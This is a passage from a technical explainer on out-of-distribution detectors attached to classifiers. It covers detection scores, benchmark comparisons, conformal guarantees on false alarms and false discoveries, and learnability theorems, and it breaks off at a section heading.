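# Out-of-distribution detectors paired with prediction models: what the detector guarantees and what it leaves unexplained

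## How a detector is attached to a classifier

An out-of-distribution detector is a program that checks the inputs to a prediction model and rejects those that look unlike the model's training data. The model is most often a classifier, which assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "tumour" or "no tumour" for a scan. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same probability distribution as the labelled examples used to train the classifier, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. When the detector rejects an input, the classifier's answer is not used, and a person or another system handles the input instead.

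### Why a classifier answers anyway

An ordinary classifier must assign every input to one of the classes it was trained on. *COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neural network trained on pictures of horses and giraffes. If it receives a picture of an elephant, it will return "horse" or "giraffe".

It may also return that label with high confidence. For an input x, the network computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁(x), …, zₙ(x) into positive shares that add up to one:

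p(j | x) = exp zⱼ(x) / (exp z₁(x) + … + exp zₙ(x))

The label f(x) is the class with the largest share. The shares only compare the listed classes with one another, though people commonly read the largest one as the probability that the label is right. If an elephant picture produces a somewhat larger logit for "giraffe" than for "horse", the exponential magnifies the lead. A difference of five between the two logits becomes a ratio of about 150 to 1, which gives a confidence above 99% if the other classes' shares are negligible. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found an average confidence of 91%.

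Two years later, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the problem gets worse with distance from that data in a very common kind of network. A ReLU network is built from units that pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. It divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input (plus a constant). As an input x is multiplied by a larger and larger number α, αx eventually stays in a single region. From there, the gap between the leading logit and the others grows in proportion to α, so the confidence in the leading class tends to 100%. This holds for almost every x, on the mild condition that no two classes have logits with the same slopes in a region. The theorem requires inputs that can grow without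 limit, so it does not directly cover images, whose pixel values are bounded. However, the noise experiment shows that confident but meaningless predictions occur there too.

### Score, threshold and fallback

A detector adds the missing option to decline. It computes a score s(x), higher for more familiar inputs, and compares it with a threshold t:

π(x) = 1 (accept) if s(x) ≥ t, and π(x) = 0 (reject) otherwise.

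The accepted inputs form a set A. Classifier and detector together make up the combined system, which returns f(x) when x is in A and "reject" when it is not. (Some authors define the score the other way round, with high values for strange inputs, which changes nothing except the direction of the inequality.)

The detector can raise a false alarm, by rejecting an in-distribution input, or make a miss, by accepting an OOD input. Raising t produces more false alarms and fewer misses. Designers usually choose t using a calibration set of in-distribution examples kept out of training. They might score 1,000 such examples, sort the scores and put t at the 51st lowest, so that the detector accepts 950 of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) gave 95% as a typical share to accept, and it is still the convention. The procedure uses no OOD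 examples, which is convenient because nobody knows beforehand what OOD inputs will turn up. Under certain conditions it also gives a guarantee on the rate of false alarms, but not on the rate of misses.

What happens after a rejection depends on the application. Hein and colleagues suggested that a self-driving car could turn to redundant sensors and that a medical system could ask a doctor to check the diagnosis. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, also want OOD inputs flagged for human review. These fallbacks take time and money, so a hospital that can spare a doctor for fifty cases a day has to set its threshold to keep rejections within that number.

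### What the score reads

Detectors differ mainly in where the score comes from. A post-hoc detector attaches to a classifier that is already trained and reads either its outputs or its features, the numbers that the network computes on the way to the logits. The alternative is a separate model trained on the inputs alone, without their labels and without reference to the classifier. (A further line of work changes the training of the classifier itself, for instance by penalising high confidence on noise images, as Hein and colleagues did.)

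The oldest post-hoc score is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced it in the same paper that reported the noise result, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits that paper with coining the phrase "out-of-distribution detection". The score is simply the classifier's confidence in its own answer:

s(x) = maxⱼ p(j | x)

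A detector can use this number even though it reaches 91% for noise, because real digits tended to get even higher values. The detector needs only a difference between the two groups.

The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combines the sizes of all the logits and leaves out the division that turns them into shares:

s(x) = log(exp z₁(x) + … + exp zₙ(x))

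The Mahalanobis score of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measures how far the input's feature vector h(x) lies from the nearest class average μⱼ, in units that allow for the usual spread of the features, which the covariance matrix Σ records:

s(x) = maxⱼ −(h(x) − μⱼ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μⱼ)

The nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues rescales every feature vector to length one, giving u(x) = h(x)/‖h(x)‖, and takes the distance to the k-th closest training example, u₍ₖ₎:

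s(x) = −‖u(x) − u₍ₖ₎‖

A density model, finally, learns from the training inputs alone how probable different inputs are, and its score is the logarithm of the estimated density:

s(x) = log p(x)

The logarithm of MSP equals the largest logit minus the energy score. Adding ten to every logit therefore raises the energy score by ten but leaves MSP unchanged, so MSP does not reflect the overall size of the logits. Liu and colleagues showed the effect with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The classifier's confidence was nearly the same for a CIFAR-10 image (1.0) and a photographed house number (0.99), but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

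The two distance scores rest on different assumptions about the shape of the training data. Lee and colleagues assumed that the features of each class form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud and that all the clouds have the same spread. Sun and colleagues tested that assumption on trained networks and found that it failed, which is one reason their score assumes no particular shape. Their nearest-neighbour detector needs more storage, because it has to keep and search a set of training features, whereas a Mahalanobis detector keeps only a few averages and one matrix, as Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*. Their own method is a compromise between the two. It records the lowest and highest value of each feature within groups of similar training examples, and counts how many features of a new input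 fall outside those limits.

A density model can serve as a detector if the classifier refuses to predict on inputs to which the model assigns low density, an idea that goes back at least to 1994. However, inputs unlike the training data can receive high density. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained a density model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured how many bits per pixel value it needed to encode new images, where fewer bits mean a higher density. It needed 3.46 for unseen CIFAR-10 images but only 2.39 for house numbers, which were not in its training data, so a detector using this score would have accepted the house numbers more readily than the CIFAR-10 images. Two other types of density model showed the same pattern. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019)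 traced the effect to a bias towards simple images and proposed a score that corrects for it. The problem is with raw density, so other detectors built on these models may still work. But the result shows that a reasonable definition of familiarity can differ from what people mean by the word, a problem that post-hoc scores have in a different form.

### Novel classes and covariate shift

Inputs can be out-of-distribution for different reasons. The elephant belongs to a novel class, one the classifier has no label for, so any answer is wrong. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct labels stay the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct label for a horse is still "horse" at night, and the classifier may or may not get it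 right.

A detector should reject inputs from a novel class. Whether it should reject inputs under covariate shift depends on whether the classifier still works on them. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark for detectors, takes the position that a classifier should recognise a blurry dog as a dog. Its "full-spectrum" tests therefore treat such pictures as in-distribution and count rejecting one as a false alarm. Someone who defines OOD by the source of the data would count the same rejection as correct.

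The choice matters because current scores respond to both kinds of change. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested whether detectors could separate altered pictures of known classes from ordinary pictures of novel ones. Most did only somewhat better than guessing. The energy score rated the known-class picture as more in-distribution in 59% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Only the two versions of the paper's own method reached about 80%.

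### Measuring a detector

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random out-of-distribution (OOD) input. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. AUROC has the advantage of not requiring a choice of threshold. The other common measure, usually called FPR95, sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, then gives the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses and accepts as well.

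AUROC and the miss rate can change by very different amounts. When Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with the energy score on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the average AUROC over six OOD datasets rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, while the miss rate fell from 51% to 33%. An operator who has to run the system at one threshold would care much more about the drop in misses.

Zhang and colleagues compared many detectors under the same conditions. The table gives some of their AUROCs, in per cent, for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and ImageNet-1K (a thousand classes). "Near" OOD images resemble the training data or are hard to tell from it, while "far" ones, such as textures, are easier to distinguish. ASH, a 2023 method, prunes and rescales the classifier's features and then computes an energy score.

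| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

Of these five detectors, ASH ranks first on ImageNet-1K and last on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-1K, the 2016 baseline scores within about two points of the best of the five on near-OOD images.

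In 2026, OpenOOD is still a standard benchmark, and MSP, energy and nearest-neighbour distance are still the usual baselines. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) also includes Mahalanobis++, a 2025 version of the Mahalanobis detector that rescales the features to length one before measuring distance. Several of the stronger methods adjust the features before applying the energy score. ReAct clips unusually large values, while ASH and SCALE rescale the features. Catalyst, from Hassan and colleagues, multiplies an existing score by a factor computed from an earlier stage of the network.

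No detector works best with every classifier. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers with the same architecture but different training. SCALE had the best average rank, but its results varied a lot between classifiers. The particular pairing of detector and classifier accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone. Training recipes that raised the classifier's accuracy above the baseline tended, if anything, to make detection slightly worse. A published AUROC therefore applies only to the detector, classifier and test images used, and anyone who switches to a better classifier has to measure it again.

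The published figures may also be too high. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) examined detectors that designers fit partly on OOD images and then test on other images from the same OOD dataset. The reported gains grew as the fitting became more elaborate, but not when the whole dataset was held out. The paper found no such inflation where designers tuned a single constant on the dataset that the benchmark reserves for tuning.

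### Ten thousand inputs

AUROC doesn't account for how common OOD inputs are, because it always compares one OOD input with one in-distribution input. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that it is not ideal when one kind is much rarer than the other, which is usually the case in practice.

Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive and 1% belong to novel classes. The rest are in-distribution, or "normal". The detector rejects 5% of the normal inputs and 80% of the novel ones. The classifier is right on 95% of normal inputs, and its errors on them are independent of the detector's rejections. It is always wrong on novel inputs.

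| | Inputs | Rejected | Answered | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9,900 | 495 | 9,405 | about 470 |
| Novel class | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 10,000 | 575 | 9,425 | about 490 |

These assumptions are not pessimistic. Hassan and colleagues report that, on four common OOD datasets for ImageNet and at a 5% false alarm rate, SCALE misses 22% of OOD images and Catalyst combined with ReAct misses 17%, compared with 65% for MSP.

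Even so, only 80 of the 575 rejected inputs are novel, so a person who reviews the rejections will find a normal input about six times out of seven. The error rate among the inputs that get an answer is about 5.2%. Without the detector it would have been 5.95%, from 495 errors on normal inputs and 100 on novel ones. The detector removes four fifths of the errors on novel inputs, which are the errors it was meant for, but the overall error rate falls only slightly because most errors were on normal inputs to begin with. Errors on normal inputs make up about 96% of those that remain.

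If 10% of the inputs were novel, the same detector would look much better. It would reject 1,250 inputs, 800 of them novel, and cut the error rate from 14.5% to about 7.2%. Its AUROC would be the same in both cases.

The assumption that errors and rejections are independent holds for some detectors but not others. Krumpl and colleagues measured how well a detector's score separates a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones on in-distribution images. For GRAM, which uses statistics of the features at many depths of the network, the AUROC was 50%, which is no better than chance and consistent with the example. For MSP it was 85%. An MSP detector would therefore catch some ordinary mistakes along with the novel inputs, although it is much worse than GRAM at catching the novel ones.

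The rates in the example were assumed. In a real deployment, somebody has to say where they come from, and the cases that follow can be read as attempts to do so. Does the method guarantee a limit on false alarms, on misses, or on the errors of the combined system? Which inputs does the guarantee cover, given that novel ones may come from anywhere? And what can anyone explain about a particular answer or rejection?

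## A threshold set on known data: a guarantee on false alarms

In the example of the 10,000 inputs, the detector rejected 5% of the normal inputs and 80% of the novel ones. An operator can guarantee the 5% rate with conformal anomaly detection. Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2022), in *iDECODe*, trace this method to Laxhammar and Falkman, who proposed it in 2011 and introduced a faster version in 2015 that uses a separate calibration set. The faster version is now standard.

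### The p-value and its proof

The operator trains the classifier, settles on a score s, and then scores n calibration inputs x₁, …, xₙ that played no part in the training. When a new input x arrives, the operator counts the calibration inputs that look at least as strange, meaning that their scores are no higher than s(x). Adding one to the count and dividing by n + 1 gives the conformal p-value:

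p(x) = (1 + number of i with s(xᵢ) ≤ s(x)) / (n + 1)

The detector rejects x if p(x) ≤ α, where α is the false alarm rate the operator will tolerate. With n = 999 calibration inputs and α = 0.05, an input that scores higher than only 12 of them has a p-value of 13/1,000, so the detector rejects it. This rule is equivalent to rejecting any input that scores below the l-th lowest calibration score, where l is α(n + 1) rounded down. Here l = 50.

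The added one in the conformal rule matters most when the calibration set is small. Suppose there are 20 calibration inputs and the operator sets the threshold at the second-lowest score, so that the detector accepts 19 of them. A new normal input will score below that threshold with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. The conformal rule sets the threshold at the lowest score instead, which reduces the probability to 1/21, or 4.8%.

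The proof uses the rank of s(x) among the calibration scores. Suppose x is a normal input. The n calibration inputs and x are then exchangeable, which means that every order in which they might have arrived is equally probable. (Independent draws from a single distribution are always exchangeable.) Since the operator fixed s beforehand, the n + 1 scores are exchangeable too. If no two scores are equal, the rank r of s(x), counted from the lowest, is therefore equally likely to be any number from 1 to n + 1. There are r − 1 calibration scores below s(x), so p(x) = r/(n + 1), and the detector rejects x exactly when r ≤ l. The probability of that is l/(n + 1), which is at most α. Ties can only raise the count, and with it the p-value, so they make false alarms rarer.

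The bound is also nearly exact. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) notes that when scores are continuous, the false alarm probability lies between l/(n + 1) and α, which differ by less than 1/(n + 1).

The argument holds whatever the shape of the data or the quality of the network, as long as the score treats calibration inputs and new inputs alike. If the classifier has trained on the calibration images, they will tend to score as more familiar than new ones, and the detector will raise too many alarms. The score can include randomness. Kaur and colleagues apply random transformations, such as rotations, to each image and measure how far the model's response differs from the one it learned on normal images. The ranking argument still holds because each image gets its own independent draw of transformations.

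The formula cannot give a p-value smaller than 1/(n + 1), so an operator who wants a false alarm rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 calibration inputs before the detector can reject anything.

### The rate for one calibration set

The probability in the proof averages over both the new input and the calibration set, as though the operator collected a new set for each input. In practice, the operator collects one set and uses it for months. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) therefore distinguishes the average ("marginal") guarantee from a "calibration-conditional" one, which applies to the set in use.

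The spread between sets has an exact form. Let F(t) be the share of normal inputs that score below t. For a given calibration set, the realised false alarm rate is F(s₍ₗ₎), where s₍ₗ₎ is the l-th lowest calibration score. If scores are continuous, the values F(s(x₁)), …, F(s(xₙ)) are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The realised rate is therefore the l-th smallest of n uniform random numbers, and this follows a Beta(l, n + 1 − l) distribution, with

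mean = l/(n + 1), variance = l(n + 1 − l) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2))

For α = 0.05 and n = 99, l is 5. Across calibration sets, the realised false-alarm rate has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, and roughly one set in ten gives a rate above 7.9%. With n = 999, l is 50, the standard deviation falls to about 0.7 points, and roughly one set in ten gives a rate above 5.9%.

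In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) tested the predicted distribution of false alarm rates on photographs of house numbers. They divided about 530,000 images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000. With α at 10%, they calibrated on each set in turn and measured the false alarm rate on the remaining images. A Beta distribution fitted to the 53 rates had parameters close to the theoretical ones.

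A lower target false alarm rate α requires more calibration data, because the spread of the actual rate relative to α shrinks roughly as 1/√(nα). Even with 1,600 calibration inputs and a 1% target, the actual rate has about a 3% chance of exceeding 1.5%.

A lower threshold makes the realised false alarm rate less likely to exceed α. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) uses the Beta law to find the highest threshold that keeps this rate at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ. For α = 5% and δ = 10%, the threshold moves from the fifth-lowest score to the second-lowest when n = 99, and from the 50th-lowest to the 41st-lowest when n = 999. The average false alarm rate falls to 2% in the first case and 4.1% in the second, but the detector misses more OOD inputs. Bates and colleagues give a stronger correction that covers all values of α at once,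 so an operator can choose the threshold after looking at the scores. This correction is more conservative. With 1,000 calibration inputs and δ = 10%, one version raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038.

### Several scores at once

Since no single score is best for every classifier and every kind of OOD input, a designer may combine several. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) sets three detectors to a 5% false-alarm rate each and accepts only the inputs that pass all three. The 5% guarantee holds for each detector but doesn't cover the three combined. If they raised false alarms independently, the combined rate would be 14.3%, and if they never raised one on the same input, it would be 15%.

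Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, pay for the extra chances of a false alarm with stricter cut-offs. They compute a conformal p-value for each of K scores, sort them from smallest to largest, and reject the input if, for any i, the i-th smallest is at most

αi / (C·K), where C = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)

The sum makes the test valid however the scores depend on one another, which matters because they all come from the same input. The margin ε allows for an unlucky calibration set. If the set is large enough for the chosen ε, the false alarm rate stays at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ. The cut-offs are strict. With 11 scores, α = 10% and ε = 1, one score can trigger a rejection by itself only if its p-value is below about 0.0015. The test also rejects the input if all 11 p-values are below 0.0166.

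Combining scores makes detection more consistent across OOD datasets. For a ResNet34 classifier trained on CIFAR-10, Magesh and colleagues combined Mahalanobis and GRAM scores from five depths of the network with the energy score. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the combination detected 97.0% to 98.0% of the images in each of four OOD datasets, while energy alone detected 73% to 81% and GRAM alone 92% to 96%. For a second network, DenseNet, energy alone detected 42% to 97%, depending on the OOD dataset, and the combination detected 95% to 98%.

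Reehorst and Schniter instead merge the scores into one number first and calibrate that number once, so the guarantee needs no penalty for the number of scores. They convert each score to a z-value, the number of standard deviations it would lie below or above average if scores on normal inputs followed a bell curve. A z-value below −0.25 contributes −z²/2 to the total, while a higher one contributes only z/4 plus a small constant, so a few very strange scores outweigh many reassuring ones. The formula wrongly treats the scores as independent, but this can affect only the catch rate, because calibration gives the same guarantee for any formula.

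With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and a false alarm rate of 5%, their combination of 24 scores caught 99% of house numbers and about 95% of the images from two other datasets, but only 54% of images from CIFAR-100, whose classes are different but whose pictures look much alike. Its average was 86%, compared with 82% for the best earlier method they tested and 47% for MSP. (For these comparisons they set the threshold on the test images themselves, so the figures measure how well the scores separate the two groups and do not test the guarantee.)

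### False discoveries in a batch

A person who reviews rejected inputs may care more about the share of rejections that are mistaken than about the false alarm rate. In the example of the 10,000 inputs, that share was 86%, even though the false alarm rate was exactly 5%. The expected value of this share is called the false discovery rate.

The usual way to control the false discovery rate is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of a batch of m inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kq/m, where q is the highest false discovery rate the operator will tolerate, and rejects the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Suppose q is 20% and the procedure rejects 100 of the 10,000 inputs, 9,900 of which are normal. The cut-off is then 100 × 0.2/10,000 = 0.002. About 20 normal inputs will fall below it by chance, so about 80 of the rejected inputs are novel,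 which meets the 20% target. But the detector now has to recognise those 80 at a false alarm rate of 0.2% instead of 5%. A calibration set of 300 could not produce a p-value that low.

Conformal p-values depend on one another because they all share one calibration set. If that set happens to contain too few odd-looking inputs, every p-value in the batch comes out too small. Bates and colleagues proved that, despite this dependence, the procedure keeps the false discovery rate to at most q times the share of normal inputs in the batch. The same dependence does invalidate Fisher's combination test, a classical method that pools the p-values to test whether a batch contains any OOD inputs. With large samples and three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, a Fisher test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time on average, and about 72% of the time or more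 for one calibration set in ten.

The false discovery guarantee is again an average over calibration sets. Bates and colleagues tested it on seven standard datasets, with one outlier in every ten test inputs and a target false discovery rate of 20%. They scored inputs with an isolation forest, which rates an input as strange if a few random cuts separate it from the rest. The table gives results for five of the datasets, in per cent. The "worst tenth" column gives the false discovery rate that one calibration set in ten exceeded, and the last two columns show the effect of the stricter calibration-conditional p-values.

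| Dataset | False discoveries, average | False discoveries, worst tenth | Outliers caught | False discoveries, worst tenth (strict) | Outliers caught (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 19.6 | 22.8 | 98.1 | 19.8 | 98.0 |
| Credit card | 19.1 | 22.8 | 67.9 | 20.2 | 61.1 |
| Digits | 20.2 | 26.6 | 41.7 | 17.3 | 9.6 |
| Mammography | 18.7 | 28.6 | 17.6 | 17.0 | 5.9 |
| Cover | 9.9 | 29.7 | 1.2 | 14.8 | 0.6 |

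The average false discovery rates stay within the target, apart from sampling noise, but an unlucky operator can end up with nearly 30% false discoveries. The stricter p-values bring the rate in the worst tenth of cases down to about 20% or below. With them, the detector still catches almost as many outliers on Shuttle, where they are easy to detect, but loses most of the ones it would otherwise catch on Digits. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, got much the same result for Shuttle with ordinary conformal p-values, with 18% false discoveries and 99% of the outliers caught.

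Benjamini–Hochberg bounds only the expected share of rejections that are mistaken. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds the share itself, for all thresholds simultaneously.

### When normal inputs change

Every guarantee so far assumes that new normal inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Suppose a hospital calibrates its detector on scans from one machine and then buys another. If the scores of normal scans follow a bell curve and the new machine lowers every score by one standard deviation, the detector will reject 26% of the new machine's normal scans instead of 5%. Doctors have to look at every rejected scan, even under a definition that counts the new machine's scans as OOD.

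The way calibration data are collected can cause the same problem from the start. *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) considers a detector of adversarial prompts to a language model. If the developers collect reference prompts from a selected group of users, harmless prompts from everyone else follow a different distribution, and the false discovery guarantee no longer holds. Developers who know how the two groups differ can restore it by giving more weight to the calibration inputs that the selection underrepresented. Data recorded over time raise a related problem, because neighbouring video frames resemble each other and are not exchangeable with frames from another day. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), a robotics paper, handles this by assuming that whole trajectories are exchangeable.

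A calibration set may also contain a few OOD inputs that nobody noticed. According to *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025), this usually makes the detector reject too few inputs. If 20 of 1,000 calibration inputs are novel and have the lowest scores, the 50th-lowest score overall is only the 30th-lowest among the normal inputs. The false alarm rate then drops to about 3%, and the detector misses more OOD inputs. The false alarm rate can also rise if the contaminating inputs look very familiar. If 100 of the 1,000 were like that, it would be 50/901, or 5.5%.

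An operator can watch for drift by checking whether the p-values stay evenly spread between 0 and 1, as they should while nothing changes. However, *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructs a large shift that this check cannot detect. The data were pairs of numbers (x, y) from a two-dimensional bell curve, and the score was the probability density of y given x. When the centre of the data moved from (0, 0) to (2, 2), a statistic that grows as the p-values become uneven passed 10²⁵⁵. When the centre moved much further, to (20, 10), the p-values stayed perfectly even, because that move leaves the relation between x and y unchanged. Predictions of y from x also remained valid, so missing the shift did no harm to that task, but an operator who took even p-values as proof that the inputs had not changed would be wrong.

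### A detector that scores at random

Suppose that a detector ignores its input and takes s(x) from a random number generator. The n + 1 scores are exchangeable, so the ranking argument, the Beta law and the false discovery guarantee all still apply. The detector rejects 5% of normal inputs, as guaranteed, but it also rejects 5% of novel inputs because it cannot tell them apart. Among the 10,000 inputs, it would reject 495 normal ones and 5 novel ones, and the error rate on the rest would be 5.95%, the same as with no detector. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that conformal methods in general keep their guarantee when the scores are random, even though the output is useless.

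Real detectors sometimes perform close to chance. In Reehorst and Schniter's tests with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, a Mahalanobis detector set to a 5% false alarm rate caught 5.1% of the images from one OOD dataset and 4.3% from another. Magesh and colleagues, using a Mahalanobis score on a different network, caught 91% and 85% of images from datasets of the same names. Their higher false alarm rate of 10% explains very little of the gap. A detector can even do worse than chance. When Reehorst and Schniter removed cars from the CIFAR-10 classes and treated them as novel, CSI, an established method, rejected only 13.5% of the cars at a false alarm rate set to 25%.

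The false alarm guarantee would have held equally in all of these cases, because its proof uses only normal inputs. Magesh and colleagues state that the catch rate cannot be guaranteed theoretically without prior information about the OOD inputs that may arrive. Researchers in learnability theory study how much information would be enough.

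## Which novel inputs can be caught: the learnability theorems

The usual framework for this question is PAC learning ("probably approximately correct"), which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. An algorithm PAC-learns a task if, given enough examples, it will probably produce a rule whose error rate is close to the lowest possible. In the standard version, the examples are labelled and come from both sides of the boundary the algorithm has to find. A detector's designer usually has examples from only one side. In *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) quote Valiant on this difficulty: one can reasonably discuss how the attributes of elephants are distributed, but perhaps not those of non-elephants.

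Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, set up the problem as follows. A learning algorithm receives n normal inputs and returns a detector. Test inputs then come from a mixture in which a share α are OOD and the rest are normal. (In the previous section, α was the false alarm rate an operator would tolerate. Here it is the share of OOD inputs.) The detector's risk is the probability that it makes a mistake on a test input:

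risk = (1 − α) × false alarm rate + α × miss rate

Fang and colleagues also count wrong labels on accepted inputs, but the main difficulty arises even if those errors are ignored. If α is small, the risk can be low even when the detector misses many OOD inputs. When 1% of inputs are OOD, a detector that accepts everything has a miss rate of 100% and a risk of 1%.

The designer specifies a collection of possible pairs of normal and OOD distributions, without knowing which pair is the real one. OOD detection is learnable for that collection if some algorithm's expected risk approaches the lowest possible as the sample size n grows, at a rate that holds for every pair. The collection has to exclude some pairs, because Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no method can guarantee better than chance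 without assumptions about which OOD distributions are relevant. For example, if the OOD distribution is almost identical to the normal one, any detector will reject both kinds of input at almost the same rate.

### When the distributions overlap

Suppose that normal inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and OOD inputs between 1 and 3. Whether the detector should accept numbers between 1 and 2 depends on α, the share of inputs that are OOD. If α is 10%, it should accept them, which misses half of the OOD inputs and gives a risk of 5%. If α is 90%, it should reject them, which causes false alarms on half of the normal inputs and again gives a risk of 5%. But the training examples are all normal, so they look the same in both cases. An algorithm that accepts these numbers will have a risk of 45% when α is 90%, however many examples it receives.

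Fang and colleagues proved that a single overlapping pair can make detection unlearnable in this way. Their theorem assumes that α may take any value and that the rules the algorithm can choose from include one with no false alarms and one with no misses, such as "accept everything" and "reject everything". They also proved impossibility results for AUROC, so using a metric that needs no threshold does not remove the problem.

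Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that overlap no longer rules out learning if the designer knows α, although learning then means approaching a lowest possible risk that is above zero. Overlap can also make it a mistake to design the detector and the classifier separately. In one of their examples, inputs from two equally common classes and OOD inputs all have the same distribution, and α is 40%. The best detector accepts everything because most inputs are normal. The classifier then has to guess between two labels, so the combined system is wrong 70% of the time. A system that rejected everything would be wrong only 60% of the time. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that when the distributions do not overlap, an algorithm that can learn each part separately can simply combine them.

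### A known gap on a line

Detection becomes much easier if normal and OOD inputs are separated by a known minimum distance. Suppose inputs are points on a line, normal inputs lie between 0 and 10, and no OOD input lies within 0.1 of any point where normal inputs occur. The detector accepts a new input if it lies within 0.1 of some training example. Any such input is too close to be OOD, so the miss rate is zero, even with very few examples.

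To bound the false alarms, divide the range into 100 pieces of length 0.1. One training example anywhere in a piece makes the detector accept the whole piece. A normal input can therefore raise a false alarm only if all n training examples fell outside its piece. For a piece with probability p, the chance that this happens and the new input lands there is p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than 1/(en), where e ≈ 2.718. Adding up the pieces gives

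expected false alarm rate ≤ 100/(en)

This bound is 3.7% for 1,000 training examples and 0.37% for 10,000. It allows for the worst possible distribution. If normal inputs are spread evenly, 1,000 examples bring the rate below 0.005%.

*Estimation of surface area* (2020) traces the rule to Devroye and Wise, who proposed it in 1980 to estimate the region that a sample comes from. The rule is a simple form of nearest-neighbour detection, and Fang and colleagues note that Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour detector learns successfully under a similar gap condition. In d dimensions, Garov and Chaudhuri's argument uses cubes instead of pieces of the line. If the normal inputs lie within a distance R of one another and the gap is τ, it uses up to (2√d·R/τ)ᵈ cubes. With ten dimensions and R ten times τ, that is about 10¹⁸ cubes, and the number of examples needed for a given guarantee grows at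 least in proportion to the number of cubes. Data that occupy only a small part of the space would need fewer examples.

The calculation on the line also relied on knowing that the range was 0 to 10. If the designer knows the gap but not the range, no sample size fixed in advance is enough, because the normal inputs might be scattered over far more than n places. Garov and Chaudhuri therefore distinguish two standards. Detection is uniformly learnable if one sample size, set by the desired accuracy and confidence, works for every pair in the collection. It is non-uniformly learnable if the algorithm may decide when to stop drawing examples, provided that it eventually stops and its detector meets the accuracy target with the stated confidence. The number of examples then depends on the unknown distribution.

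Knowing the gap is enough to meet the second standard on an unbounded line. The algorithm can draw one example and then 738 more. It can then centre an interval on the first example and extend it equally in both directions, just far enough to reach the most distant of the others. With 97.5% confidence, this interval contains at least 99.5% of normal inputs. Its length determines how many more examples the algorithm needs.

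### Without the gap

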